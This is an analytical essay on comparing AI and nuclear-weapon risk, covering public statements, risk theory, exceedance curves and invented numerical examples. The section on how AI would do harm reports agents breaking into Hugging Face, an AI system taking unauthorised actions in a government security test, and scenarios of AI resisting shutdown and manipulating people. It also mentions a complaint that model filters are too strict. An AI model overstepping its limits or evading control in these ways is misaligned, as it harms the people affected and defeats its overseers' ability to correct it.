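# Is AI Riskier Than Nuclear Weapons? Whether the Comparison Makes Sense and What It Does to Belief

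## What it means to call AI riskier than nuclear weapons

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, from writing software to planning an experiment. Nuclear weapons release the energy of atomic nuclei. Nine states have them, and one has used them in war, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Since about 2014, scientists, business leaders and politicians have compared AI to nuclear weapons to convey how dangerous AI is or may become. A statement like this is called a nuclear comparison. It is a kind of risk comparison, which relates the size or seriousness of one risk to that of another, as when a doctor tells a nervous flyer that the drive to the airport is more dangerous than the flight.

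Three well-known people compared AI to nuclear weapons in September 2026. Staff at AI companies had resigned with public warnings, and on September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of more powerful models. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, responded by pointing to his 2014 post saying that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern AI, told AFP that AI was "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons". Two weeks later Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said of AI, "This makes nuclear weapons look like nothing."

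In these statements, Musk and Gates claimed that AI is the larger risk, while Bengio claimed that it is the same sort of danger, at least in some respect that matters for dealing with it. A third claim is that AI deserves as much attention and effort as nuclear weapons get. These claims are logically separate. Someone could doubt that AI will ever kill as many people as a nuclear war might and still think that rival states need a treaty on it. Someone else could believe AI is the larger risk and still give their money to nuclear arms control because they think people in that field know how to use it.

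### Claims about size

Among those who call AI the greater danger, Musk has done so longest. In a 2014 post he said it was "potentially" more dangerous than nuclear weapons. At the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2018 he called it "far more dangerous than nukes" and argued that it needed public oversight, since nobody would let just anyone build warheads. In September 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Илон Маск заявил, что ИИ может быть опаснее ядерного оружия* (2026), he replied to the 2014 post, noting that it was twelve years old, and endorsed Amodei's proposal to slow down. He has usually not said what AI would do to people or how likely he thinks it is.

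*'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) draws together two interviews with Gates. On NBC's *Meet the Press*, he said that AI was powerful enough to drive events that would cause a billion deaths. He told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that AI could already help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions, and that small groups could now use it to make a pathogen "worse than smallpox", which once took the resources of a state. He called this misuse imminent and ranked it above the longer-term risk that AI systems escape human control.

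Gates is therefore comparing something narrower than "AI" with nuclear weapons. Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, previewed the NBC interview under the line "There's never been a weapon as powerful." The full sentence names the weapon: "the combination of people with ill intent using the latest AI tools". In his main example, a germ would kill people. He does not mean that AI systems will turn on humanity, so doubting that machines will rebel does not answer his argument.

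His case is also stronger for cyberattack than for biology. *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) reported his view that AI crossed a danger threshold in each area early in 2026. For cyberattack he could point to observable evidence, since models find security bugs in code that people had been checking for more than twenty years. For biology he said that small groups could now design new pathogens, but an attacker would still have to make the pathogen, keep it alive and spread it.

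In October Gates repeated the claim to the Vatican's media, this time adding a possible benefit. 冷眸 (2026), in *比尔·盖茨最新专访*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported his view that AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons and may also be more beneficial than nuclear energy, and urged readers to consider the two claims together. The article's headline keeps the second "may" but drops the first. The headline of Secolo d'Italia's *IA, parla Bill Gates* (2026) makes a similar change, calling AI "more dangerous" than the weapons but only "potentially" better than the energy. Omitting the first qualifier matters because "may be more dangerous" can be true of a technology that never hurts anyone.

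### Claims about likeness

Bengio's comparison concerned governance. In RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he went on to say that countries must manage AI through "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards". He did describe an extreme scenario that ended in the destruction of humanity, but he did not say whether it was more or less likely than nuclear war, or worse. The Norwegian engineering weekly Teknisk Ukeblad accurately quoted his sentence about an international challenge in *Professor med KI-advarsel*, but the headline said only that AI "is like nuclear weapons". Someone who read only the headline could easily think he was comparing the size of the risks.

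Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can also reassure people. In 2023 Gates compared AI to both nuclear weapons and cars to argue that people could manage the new risk as they had managed older ones. Pringle (2023), in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*, quoted him in the headline as saying "It's not as grim as some people think". By August 2026 he had become far more worried but still drew on the nuclear precedent. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) summarised an essay in which he proposed an international organisation that borrowed elements of nuclear oversight, and described risks in cybersecurity, biology, human relationships and AI control as "flashing either yellow or red".

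Pope Leo XIV drew a moral parallel between AI and nuclear weapons when he presented his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026. He said that AI "needs to be disarmed", then recalled the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament (Leo XIV, 2026). He saw in both a great technical power that calls for moral judgment and public control. That is true of many technologies, so the claim is easy to accept but implies little about how many people AI might kill.

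The strength of a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons depends on which feature it compares. Both involve rivalry between states and have consequences that cross borders. But AI is mostly a civilian product, private companies lead its development, and anyone can copy the files of a published model at almost no cost.

### The priority claim and the CAIS statement

The most influential nuclear comparison is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published on May 30, 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at Cambridge, proposed keeping it to one sentence. CAIS explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text would let experts who disagreed about much else show that they shared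 this worry. Hundreds of experts signed, including Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Gates also signed, the same year he called the risks of AI "real but manageable".

His signature was consistent with that view, because the CAIS statement makes a claim about priority. It lists AI with pandemics and nuclear war without ranking them. A signatory could think the extinction risk from AI is a hundred times smaller than the risk of nuclear war, or ten times larger. The statement can be read as a stronger claim, though, because it uses the word "extinction" for AI and "societal-scale risks" for the other two. Fortune (2024) reported that experts saw in AI a "risk of extinction" on par with nuclear warfare. If that phrase comes from the CAIS statement, as the wording suggests, then within nine months a claim about priority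 was being reported as a claim about the size of the risk. Researchers have since asked samples of the public and of experts whether they agree with the statement, and their results are ambiguous in the same way.

People who reject the comparison object to different parts of it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, disputed the size of the risk within hours of the CAIS statement. He wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. His argument was about the technology of 2023 and would need restating for the systems of 2026. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the resemblance to nuclear weapons. They compared AI to electricity and the internet and argued against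 policies modelled on non-proliferation. In September 2026, Donald Trump dismissed the warnings about AI altogether as "hoaxes".

Two other critics criticised the speakers themselves. Teknisk Ukeblad quoted the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, who thought the American companies were asking for regulation to slow everyone behind them and stay in front. The linguist Emily Bender called the warnings part of a pattern of unfounded claims about the technology's power, and accused the companies of using talk of catastrophe to distract from harm they already cause. The charge of self-interest is a reason to discount what company executives say. It has much less force against Bengio, who runs a non-profit organisation, and it cannot by itself show that the risk is small. Bender's point about distraction is mainly about priorities, because attention to one danger may reduce attention to another.

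### Hazard, risk and catastrophe

To judge a claim about size, one first has to know what has the size. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a nuclear arsenal or an advanced AI system. A risk is what could go wrong with a hazard, how likely each outcome is, and how bad it would be. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two engineers who worked on the safety of nuclear power plants, gave the standard account in a 1981 paper, *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*. In their view, to state a risk is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and if it does happen, what are the consequences? Written out, the answer is a list of triplets

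(*s*₁, *p*₁, *x*₁), (*s*₂, *p*₂, *x*₂), …

in which each *s* is a scenario, *p* its likelihood and *x* the damage it does. The risk is the whole list, and any single number drawn from it leaves something out.

Kaplan and Garrick illustrated the difference between hazard and risk with the ocean, which is the same hazard for everybody. Crossing it in a rowing boat carries a great risk, but crossing it in a large liner carries a small one because the liner is a safeguard. By the same reasoning, nuclear weapons could be the more destructive hazard and AI the greater risk, if the safeguards around the weapons are good enough and those around AI are poor. Gates's argument relies on this difference in safeguards. He told Klein that governments built up technical expertise around nuclear weapons but have no comparable expertise in AI, which came out of the private sector.

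Most claims about the size of the risk answer no more than two of the three questions. When Gates says that AI could drive events that kill a billion people, he gives a scenario and a consequence. When Musk says "potentially more dangerous", he gives a consequence at most. Neither says how likely the event is, over how many years, or what nuclear figure he has in mind. A few people do give a likelihood. When the BBC asked Hinton about an Anthropic employee's estimate of more than a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone by 2040, he replied that 10 per cent did not seem unreasonable and added that the figure was very hard to calculate. Ranking the two risks also requires a nuclear estimate on the same scale, which forecasting studies try to provide.

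The consequence needs a threshold as well. Forecasters commonly define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, now over 800 million people, within a few years. Gates's "billion deaths" would meet that threshold, while the "hundreds of millions" he attributed to a single bioterrorist might not. Extinction is the death of all humans, though some studies also count events that leave a few thousand survivors. An existential catastrophe, an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed from 2002 on, is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Including permanent loss matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons, because it covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs to machines. "More dangerous" could refer to any of these outcomes, and the two hazards may rank differently for each.

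### How nuclear weapons would do their harm

Nuclear harm starts when a government decides to use its weapons, or when a mistake leads it to do so, such as a false alarm on a warning system or a misreading of an enemy's exercise. In the United States the president alone can order a launch, and a missile fired from one continent at another arrives in about half an hour. The explosion kills people nearby through blast and heat, and it starts fires that can merge and burn out a city. Radioactive dust, or fallout, then drifts downwind and sickens people far from the target. If enough cities burn, smoke may rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, so that people starve in countries that took no part in the war. The famine is the least certain of these steps, and much of the estimated death toll of a large war depends on it.

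The number of people who can intervene falls from many early in this sequence to almost nobody late in it. Building a bomb takes highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and fairly easy to guard, and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check that civilian stocks do not go into weapons. Once a state has an arsenal, the decision to use it rests with its leader, the leader's advisers and the officers who pass on the order. Any of them may hesitate, and a call from the other side may calm them. After launch, nobody can recall a ballistic missile, and existing defences could stop only a few. Leaders can still halt an exchange before it grows, and governments with food reserves can limit the hunger that follows.

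### How AI would do its harm

AI has no single sequence of this kind. Writers on the subject usually describe three routes.

One is misuse by people, the route that worries Gates. An attacker uses a model to design a pathogen or to break into the computers that run a power grid or a banking system, and then carries out the attack. The company that made the model can intervene first by training it to refuse, filtering requests and watching how customers use it. Gates wants governments to require such monitoring, with records that the authorities can inspect. But as Constantin noted, he also thinks Anthropic has made the filters on its strongest models too strict, so people with questions about cancer end up with a weaker one. Company controls fail once a developer publishes the model itself, since anyone can then run a copy and switch off the monitoring. Gates would let open models run only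 on platforms where governments can verify the safeguards. Others can intervene later. Firms that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious sequences, network operators can repair flaws, and health authorities can trace an outbreak and produce vaccines. None of these defenses has an equivalent during a missile's half-hour flight.

The second route is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that nobody chose for it and people cannot correct it. Bengio cited a partial precedent from July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. He fears agents that can enter any company's network, persuade people to act against their own interests, and eventually get things done in the physical world without people. The incident shows that agents can overstep the limits their developers set, but not that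 they could keep control against people determined to shut them down. Gates thinks AI cannot yet seize computers and resist a shutdown.

With AI, developers are best placed to act, and the best time is before release. Osmonbekov reported that OpenAI had paused training for the second time in less than three months to investigate agents that went outside their bounds, and that Anthropic had halted training of some unreleased models after one of its systems took unauthorised actions in a British government security test. These were voluntary decisions by competing companies. After release, operators can still switch a system off as long as they know where it is running and it does not prevent them. Nobody can say in advance when they would lose that ability, whereas the moment a missile launch becomes irreversible is known to the second.

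Finally, AI can make other dangers worse, including nuclear war. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) recorded that Nobel laureates and others signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons on July 16, 2026, at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome. Elizabeth Djinis wrote in *The New World* that it addressed the integration of AI into nuclear systems and the role of human judgment in a crisis. The signatories also expected AI to intensify economic competition between nuclear powers and raise the risk of cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure. A nuclear war that began this way would be both an AI risk and a nuclear risk, so anyone adding up the two separately has to decide where to count it. Preventing it is mostly up to the few governments that own the weapons, since they decide how much to use AI in their warning and command systems.

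## When two risks can be ranked: the logical arguments

Musk and Gates ranked AI above nuclear weapons without giving a probability for either. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell distinguishes assessments that only describe a risk in words, such as "small" or "bigger than" another risk, from those that give the probability of each outcome over a stated period. Such a description can be correct, but "bigger than" has a definite meaning only for some pairs of risks, and for some pairs no further information would settle the order.

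### Exceedance curves and dominance

Flood engineers estimate, for each level a river might reach, the chance that it goes higher in a given year. A graph of those chances is called an exceedance curve. Analysts can draw the same graph for any hazard, with the number of deaths on the horizontal axis and the chance that the hazard kills at least that many people over a stated period on the vertical axis. The curve never rises from left to right, because any event that kills at least a billion people also kills at least a million.

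Kaplan and Garrick defined a risk as a list of scenarios, with the likelihood and damage of each. They derived the curve from that list by sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up the likelihoods, starting from the worst. They objected to the common habit of defining risk as probability times consequence, because a rare disaster and a frequent small accident can have the same product. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the same warning about expected damage, the average over all scenarios weighted by their likelihoods.

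One risk dominates another when its exceedance curve is nowhere lower and somewhere higher. This is a strong result to have, because it holds however bad one thinks each death toll is, provided that more deaths are never better. To see why, pick a series of rising death tolls as thresholds. Let *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on be the chances that a hazard reaches each one, and let *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on be the extra badness of reaching each threshold from the one before. Then

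expected badness = *b*₁*P*₁ + *b*₂*P*₂ + *b*₃*P*₃ + …

If every *P* is at least as large for one hazard as for the other, that hazard's total is at least as large too, because none of the *b*s is negative. People will then agree on the order even if they disagree completely about how much worse extinction is than a bad war.

This argument fails if the curves cross. Each hazard then has the larger *P* at some thresholds, so the ranking depends on the *b*s, which express value judgments.

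### An invented example

Take two imaginary hazards, N and A, with the following chances of killing at least a given number of people.

| Deaths | Hazard N | Hazard A |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 10% | 5% |
| At least 800 million | 4% | 2% |
| All 8 billion | 0.05% | 0.4% |

N's curve is twice as high as A's at the first two thresholds, but A's is eight times as high as N's at the last. The curves cross somewhere between 800 million and 8 billion, so neither hazard dominates.

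Now suppose that deaths can only be exactly 1 million, 800 million or 8 billion. For N, the chance of exactly 1 million is 10% less 4%, or 6%, and the chance of exactly 800 million is 3.95%. Expected deaths, in millions, are

N: 6% × 1 + 3.95% × 800 + 0.05% × 8,000 ≈ 36

A: 3% × 1 + 1.6% × 800 + 0.4% × 8,000 ≈ 45

A is now the greater risk, although N is more likely to kill a million people and more likely to kill 800 million. This ranking is fragile because extinction accounts for about 70% of A's expected deaths but only 11% of N's. If A's extinction chance were halved to 0.2%, and the other 0.2% became a chance of killing 800 million, A's expected deaths would fall to about 30 million and N would again be the greater risk. A ranks higher only if its extinction chance is above about 0.27%, and in any real comparison extinction would be the outcome people know least about.

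Expected deaths is arguably the natural measure because it treats every death alike, and dividing it by the world's population gives an average person's chance of being among the victims, here 0.45% for N and 0.56% for A. But a finance ministry that must plan for any disaster on the scale of 800 million deaths has good reason to use the second row of the table, and a philosopher who cares most about human survival will use the third. Kaplan and Garrick wrote that crossing curves are "not linearly comparable" until someone chooses a function that converts each level of damage to a single scale. They allowed that anyone may do this but said it loses a great deal of information, and they wondered whether it would be better to show people both curves and ask which they preferred.

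So "A is riskier than N" is true on two measures and false on two others, and it is neither true nor false until a measure is specified. In some forecasts, the ranking of the real hazards also changes with the threshold.

### What else the order depends on

The chances in the example cover a particular period, and choosing a different period can reverse which is larger. Nuclear weapons are a "state risk": as long as the arsenals exist, each year adds another chance of war. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, accumulating year by year. Many people who worry about AI instead expect the danger to be concentrated in the years when machines overtake people, after which the catastrophe has either happened or become much less likely.

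Suppose N's 4% chance of killing 800 million builds up evenly over forty years, while A's 2% falls entirely within the first ten. Over ten years A is the greater risk, 2% against 1%. Over twenty they are equal, and over forty N is greater, 4% against 2%. A 2022 US law called for an assessment of global catastrophic risks over the next thirty years, and the research organisation RAND (2024) used that horizon to assess AI, nuclear war and four other hazards. With the invented figures, N would be the greater risk over thirty years, 3% against 2%. The contrast weakens if AI is partly a state risk too, as it would be if criminals could go on misusing published models indefinitely.

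The horizon also matters when deciding whether to slow AI down, because each year of delay is another year of exposure to nuclear war. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimated that delaying superintelligence by a year would cut AI risk by about 1%, and that this would outweigh the extra year's danger from nature, nuclear war and climate change combined. That conclusion depends on people using the extra year to make AI safer. Otherwise, delay would add nuclear risk without reducing AI risk.

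Any estimate of the chance of a man-made disaster also depends on an assumption about what people will do to prevent it. One forecaster might give hazard A a 0.4% chance of causing extinction because she expects governments to do nothing new, and another might give 0.2% because he expects them to require tests before release. Even if they agree on every fact about the technology, one could rank A above N and the other below it. The comparison is unfair if the assumption differs between hazards. For example, an estimate of nuclear risk includes the effect of existing hotlines, inspections and habits of restraint, while an estimate of AI risk may describe what happens if nobody acts.

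Expected deaths count only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. In the formula above, this affects how much worse the last step, from 800 million deaths to 8 billion, is than the first 800 million. In the original example, A outranks N if the last step is more than about 5.7 times as bad. On a plain count of deaths it is nine times as bad, so A ranks higher. If A's extinction chance is halved, the last step has to be more than 13 times as bad for A to outrank N, so N ranks higher on a plain count. But A ranks higher again for anyone who thinks the loss of all future people makes the last step 50% worse. Some philosophers deny that people who never exist lose anything, and for them the plain count stands. No discovery about AI or warheads could resolve this old dispute.

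### Where to count a nuclear war that AI causes

In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick require that the categories in their list of scenarios not overlap, so that no event falls into two of them. Writers on AI often break this condition. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts nuclear instability among the catastrophic risks of AI. It argues that fast autonomous weapons could knock out an enemy's command posts, and that AI-based intelligence could locate the missiles and submarines a country would use to strike back, so every nuclear power would have to fear losing its arsenal in a surprise attack. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) treats AI as a factor that increases other risks, and expects a military AI race between two nuclear states to make a first strike more likely. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic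 AI Risks*, divides the subject into six risks, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nuclear war was also one of the three scenarios in RAND's study of how AI might cause human extinction, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens*.

None of these works is wrong to include nuclear war, but doing so can change a ranking. In the earlier example, the chance of killing 800 million people was 4% for N and 2% for A. Suppose 1.5 points of N's 4% come from wars that would not happen without AI. If those wars count only under N, N leads by 4% to 2%. If they count only under A, A leads by 3.5% to 2.5%, even though no event has become more or less likely. If they count under both, the two figures add up to 7.5%, but the chance that either hazard causes such a catastrophe is at most 6%.

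It is sometimes right to count these wars under both N and A. Someone estimating how much safer the world would be without nuclear weapons should count all of them under N, because each one needs warheads. Someone asking the same question about advanced AI should count them under A. The answers are 4 and 3.5 percentage points. Both are correct, but they shouldn't be added, because the sum would include the same wars twice. For most purposes it is clearer to report three figures: 2.5% for nuclear wars that don't depend on AI, 2% for AI catastrophes without nuclear weapons, and 1.5% for wars that need both. The size of the last category depends partly on how far AI has entered nuclear command. AI might also prevent some wars, for example by exposing a false alarm, and a full account would subtract those.

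### Are the two hazards incomparable?

Some people think the hazards are too unlike to compare, and an official precedent supports them. Congress asked the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, to review how the Department of Homeland Security analysed risk. The resulting *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) advised against one integrated assessment of everything the department dealt with. It concluded that the risks of terrorism and natural disasters "cannot be combined in one meaningful indicator of risk", because the measures of harm and the depth of the uncertainty differ too much. Both points apply at least as well to AI and nuclear war. AI also poses several dangers. Chin's six risks differ in whether anyone intends the harm, whether people or machines do it, and whether it comes directly or through a chain of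 interacting failures.

The committee still recommended setting the risks side by side without a common metric, and it thought qualitative comparisons could help decision-makers. It objected to combining deaths, money, fear and political disruption into a single score. Comparing AI and nuclear weapons by deaths alone does not require such a score. AI can do harm by several routes, but an analyst can put all the scenarios into one list and draw one curve from it, even if the likelihoods are hard to estimate.

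The philosopher Ruth Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* defines two terms that help state what remains of the objection. Two things are incommensurable if no single unit can measure the value of both. They are incomparable in a given respect if no positive relation, such as better, worse or equally good, holds between them in that respect. Incomparable things are always incommensurable, but incommensurable things can still be comparable. For example, no unit measures both justice and mercy, yet a state's policy of proportionate punishment does more for its legitimacy than a parking warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* encourages the same usage. The lack of a common scale is therefore not enough to show that AI and nuclear weapons are incomparable.

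Chang also insists that every comparison is made in some respect, which she calls a covering consideration. Just as "the stick is greater than the billiard ball" is incomplete until the speaker adds something like "in length", "AI is riskier than nuclear weapons" is incomplete until the speaker adds something like "in the chance of killing a tenth of humanity within thirty years". Sometimes the respect does not apply to one of the items. A computer program has no explosive yield, so asking whether it has more than a warhead is like asking whether the number four is tastier than a rotten egg. Chang calls such pairs noncomparable and sees little philosophical importance in them. Much of the impatience with the nuclear comparison seems to come from pairs like these, as when people point out that software does not explode.

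Nuclear and AI risks can both be measured in deaths. A death by famine after a nuclear war and a death from an engineered virus count the same on an exceedance curve. Extreme cases are also a problem for the view that the harms can never be compared. A nuclear war that killed 800 million people would plainly be worse than an AI system that put a few hundred translators out of work.

The objection is most convincing for outcomes that a death count leaves out. In one possible future, a nuclear war kills 800 million people and the survivors rebuild within a century. In another, nobody dies but people permanently lose control of their affairs to machines. A careful person may be unable to say that either future is worse for humanity or that they are equally bad. Chang's distinctions show that incomparability is only one possible explanation. "Worse for humanity" may be too vague to give an answer,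 as "balder" may be for two men with different patterns of thinning hair. Or the two futures may be on a par, a fourth relation she proposes alongside better, worse and equal. The explanation matters because Chang holds that a choice between options can be justified only if they are comparable. Options on a par are comparable, so people would still have grounds for choosing between the two futures.

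The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen denies that gaps in a ranking are such a problem. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) imagines a man named Ashraf who can stop one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may reason as well as anyone can and still find neither at least as bad as the other. He can still rank many other pairs; for example, he would rather lose Nineveh than all of Syria. Sen calls this an incomplete, or partial, ordering. He distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option is better than. A partial ordering may have no optimal option, but a person can still reasonably pick a maximal one, as Buridan's ass should have done instead of starving between two haystacks.

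Dominance gives this kind of ordering. If we add to the example a third hazard, V, with a 1% chance of killing a million people, a 0.5% chance of killing 800 million and a 0.01% chance of killing everyone, both N and A dominate it. A government that can attend to only one of the three should choose N or A, and it can know this without deciding how bad extinction is. Such decisions often cannot wait until the ranking is complete. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen 1997) calls this "decisional inescapability".

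Dominance leaves N and A unranked rather than tied. If they were tied, any small increase in one would make it the greater hazard. But if A's extinction chance rises from 0.4% to 0.41%, its curve still crosses N's, so the pair remains unranked. Sen also distinguishes gaps in a ranking that remain after all the reasoning is done from tentative ones that more information could close. The gap between N and A is the lasting kind for anyone who will not commit to a measure, since every probability is already known. For real AI and real nuclear weapons, much of the gap is tentative, because the probabilities are also unknown.

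Sen's reply has its own problems. Partial orderings become less useful as more pairs go unranked, and if no serious hazard can be ranked against any other, they are all maximal and any choice is allowed. Partial orderings also don't determine how to divide a budget. And a series of permitted choices can leave someone worse off. An official might switch from a nuclear programme to an AI programme she cannot rank against it, and later to a slightly worse version of the nuclear programme, which she cannot rank against the AI one either. Each step is allowed, but she ends up with a worse programme than the one she started with. She can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up, but then her choices depend on her history as well as on the options before her.

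The reply also helps some nuclear comparisons more than others. A partial ordering is enough for the CAIS statement, which places AI, pandemics and nuclear war together near the top of the ordering. Musk and Gates said that AI is the greater danger, and that claim requires dominance or a stated measure.

### Controllability

When comparing the two risks, people often say that governments can control nuclear weapons but cannot control AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) gives the usual reasons, which are that bomb materials are scarce and published models are easy to copy. How this affects the ranking depends on whether we are ranking the current risk, the risk that would remain after all feasible safeguards, or the risk that a further unit of effort would remove. The following invented figures, in expected deaths, continue the example.

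| | Hazard N | Hazard A |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 36 million | 45 million |
| After all feasible safeguards | 30 million | 15 million |
| Removed by the next $1 billion | 2 million | 0.5 million |

A is the greater risk today, and N is the greater after safeguards. The next billion dollars should go to N, even though it is the smaller risk now, because the money does four times as much good there. This could easily happen in practice, since diplomats may have a list of proven nuclear measures that need only money, while AI safety researchers are still trying to find out which of their methods work.

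N's advantage would not last. Feasible safeguards can remove only 6 million of N's expected deaths, so at 2 million per billion dollars they would run out after at most $3 billion. With A there are 30 million to remove. A sensible funder would spend each billion where it removes the most expected deaths, shifting to A once the return on N fell below half a million. She might also fund research on A early, since a discovery could multiply the return on later spending there. The size of a risk matters to priorities because it limits what effort can achieve, but it does not determine how fast effort approaches that limit. Kaplan and Garrick similarly suggested that before paying for a safer reactor design, one should ask whether the same money would reduce risk more if spent on car safety or drinking water.

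If nobody can control AI, then A's 15 million in the second row of the table should be much higher, perhaps close to 45 million. AI would then be more frightening than its present risk suggests. But safeguards would remove little of that risk, so money might be better spent on delaying the technology or preparing to recover from a disaster. Speakers who cite uncontrollability as a reason to do more of everything overlook that it weakens the case for safeguards.

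"Feasible" also needs a consistent meaning. Governments could physically dismantle every nuclear warhead and forbid the training of more powerful AI models, but few people expect them to do either. Both hazards shrink to almost nothing if feasible means physically possible, but may stay close to their current levels if it means politically likely. A comparison is misleading when it uses the first sense for one hazard and the second for the other, for example by counting the disarmament that states could carry out but leaving out AI regulation because they probably will not pass it. For AI, what is feasible can also change quickly. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* describes some AI failures as one-way doors. Once a developer has published a dangerous model, nobody can collect the copies, so a safeguard that is feasible this year may not be feasible next year. By contrast, guards who protect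 a stock of plutonium well today can go on protecting it for decades.

Safeguards may also reduce the total risk by less than the risk of the attacks they block. The National Research Council committee pointed out that intelligent adversaries look for weak defences where the damage would be great, so the chance of each kind of attack changes as defenders act. If one AI company filters requests for help with pathogens, a determined attacker will turn to a company that does not. Similarly, a state that fears for its nuclear missiles may build more of them, hide them better or plan to launch sooner.

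Ranking hazards and then funding work on them from the top down is a poor method even when the ranking is right. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that it fails to achieve the most risk reduction when the benefits of different activities are uncertain and correlated. Suppose there are three programmes, each with a 50% chance of success, and money for only two. Two are AI programmes that work only if AI companies obey regulators, so they succeed or fail together. The third is a nuclear programme that does not depend on the companies. If the AI programmes score slightly higher, funding from the top of the list gives a 50% chance that at least one programme works, while funding one AI programme and the nuclear one gives 75%. Scoring each programme separately misses this difference because it comes from the correlation between the two AI programmes.

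This is one reason to compare measures instead of hazards. The National Research Council committee was more hopeful about using a single quantitative analysis to compare options for reducing risk, since one option may work against several dangers at once. An agreement to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons is an obvious example. If we rank measures, we don't have to decide whether the agreement addresses an AI risk or a nuclear one, as we would if we ranked hazards.

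Benefits also matter at this stage. Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, and that a larger one can be acceptable if it brings enough benefit or saves enough cost. Gates told the Vatican's media that AI may be both more dangerous than nuclear weapons and more beneficial than nuclear energy. Such a technology could deserve more precaution than the weapons and also more investment. The benefits would not reduce the danger, but they would increase the downside of some precautions, which would delay the good uses along with the bad.

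### Ranking with imprecise probabilities

The probabilities so far have been exact, but real estimates are uncertain. The committee noted that even mature risk assessments, for natural and industrial hazards, commonly carry an uncertainty of a factor of 3 to 10 or more. Suppose each figure for N and A could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. N's 4% chance of killing 800 million people becomes a range from 1.3% to 12%, and A's 2% becomes 0.7% to 6%. These ranges overlap from 1.3% to 6%, so either hazard could be the more likely to kill that many. A's estimated chance of causing extinction is eight times N's, but even there the ranges overlap slightly, because A's starts at 0.13% and N's reaches 0.15%. In general, if two figures can each be wrong by a factor of *k* either way, their ranges separate only when the figures differ by more than a factor of *k* × *k*, which here is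 nine.

The risk from AI is surely more uncertain than the risk from nuclear weapons. Kaplan and Garrick proposed that every list of scenarios should end with a category for those nobody has thought of, and that analysts should estimate its likelihood from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. Eighty years without an unforeseen kind of nuclear catastrophe is some evidence that such a catastrophe is unlikely. The record for AI systems that act on their own is weaker evidence, because it covers only a few years and the systems have changed repeatedly in that time.

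A range of probabilities, called an imprecise probability, is the natural way to express such ignorance. The simplest rule for ranking risks by their ranges is interval dominance, which ranks one risk above another if its lowest probability is higher than the other's highest. The rule gives no ranking when the ranges overlap. The statistician Troffaes (2018) showed in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that the rule can be too cautious, using the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%.

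One of his bets pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. Its average payoff is between 1.12 and 2.80, depending on the coin. Another pays 4.10 on heads but costs 0.30 on tails, and its average is between 0.93 and 2.78. The ranges overlap almost entirely, so interval dominance cannot choose between them. But there is only one coin, and whatever its true bias, it is the same for both bets. If *p* is the chance of heads, the first bet is ahead of the second by

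0.3 × (1 − *p*) − 0.1 × *p* = 0.3 − 0.4*p*

which is positive for every *p* below 75%. The first bet is therefore better at every bias the coin might have. The rule that uses this information compares the two options at each possible probability and only then looks for a winner. Mathematicians call it maximality.

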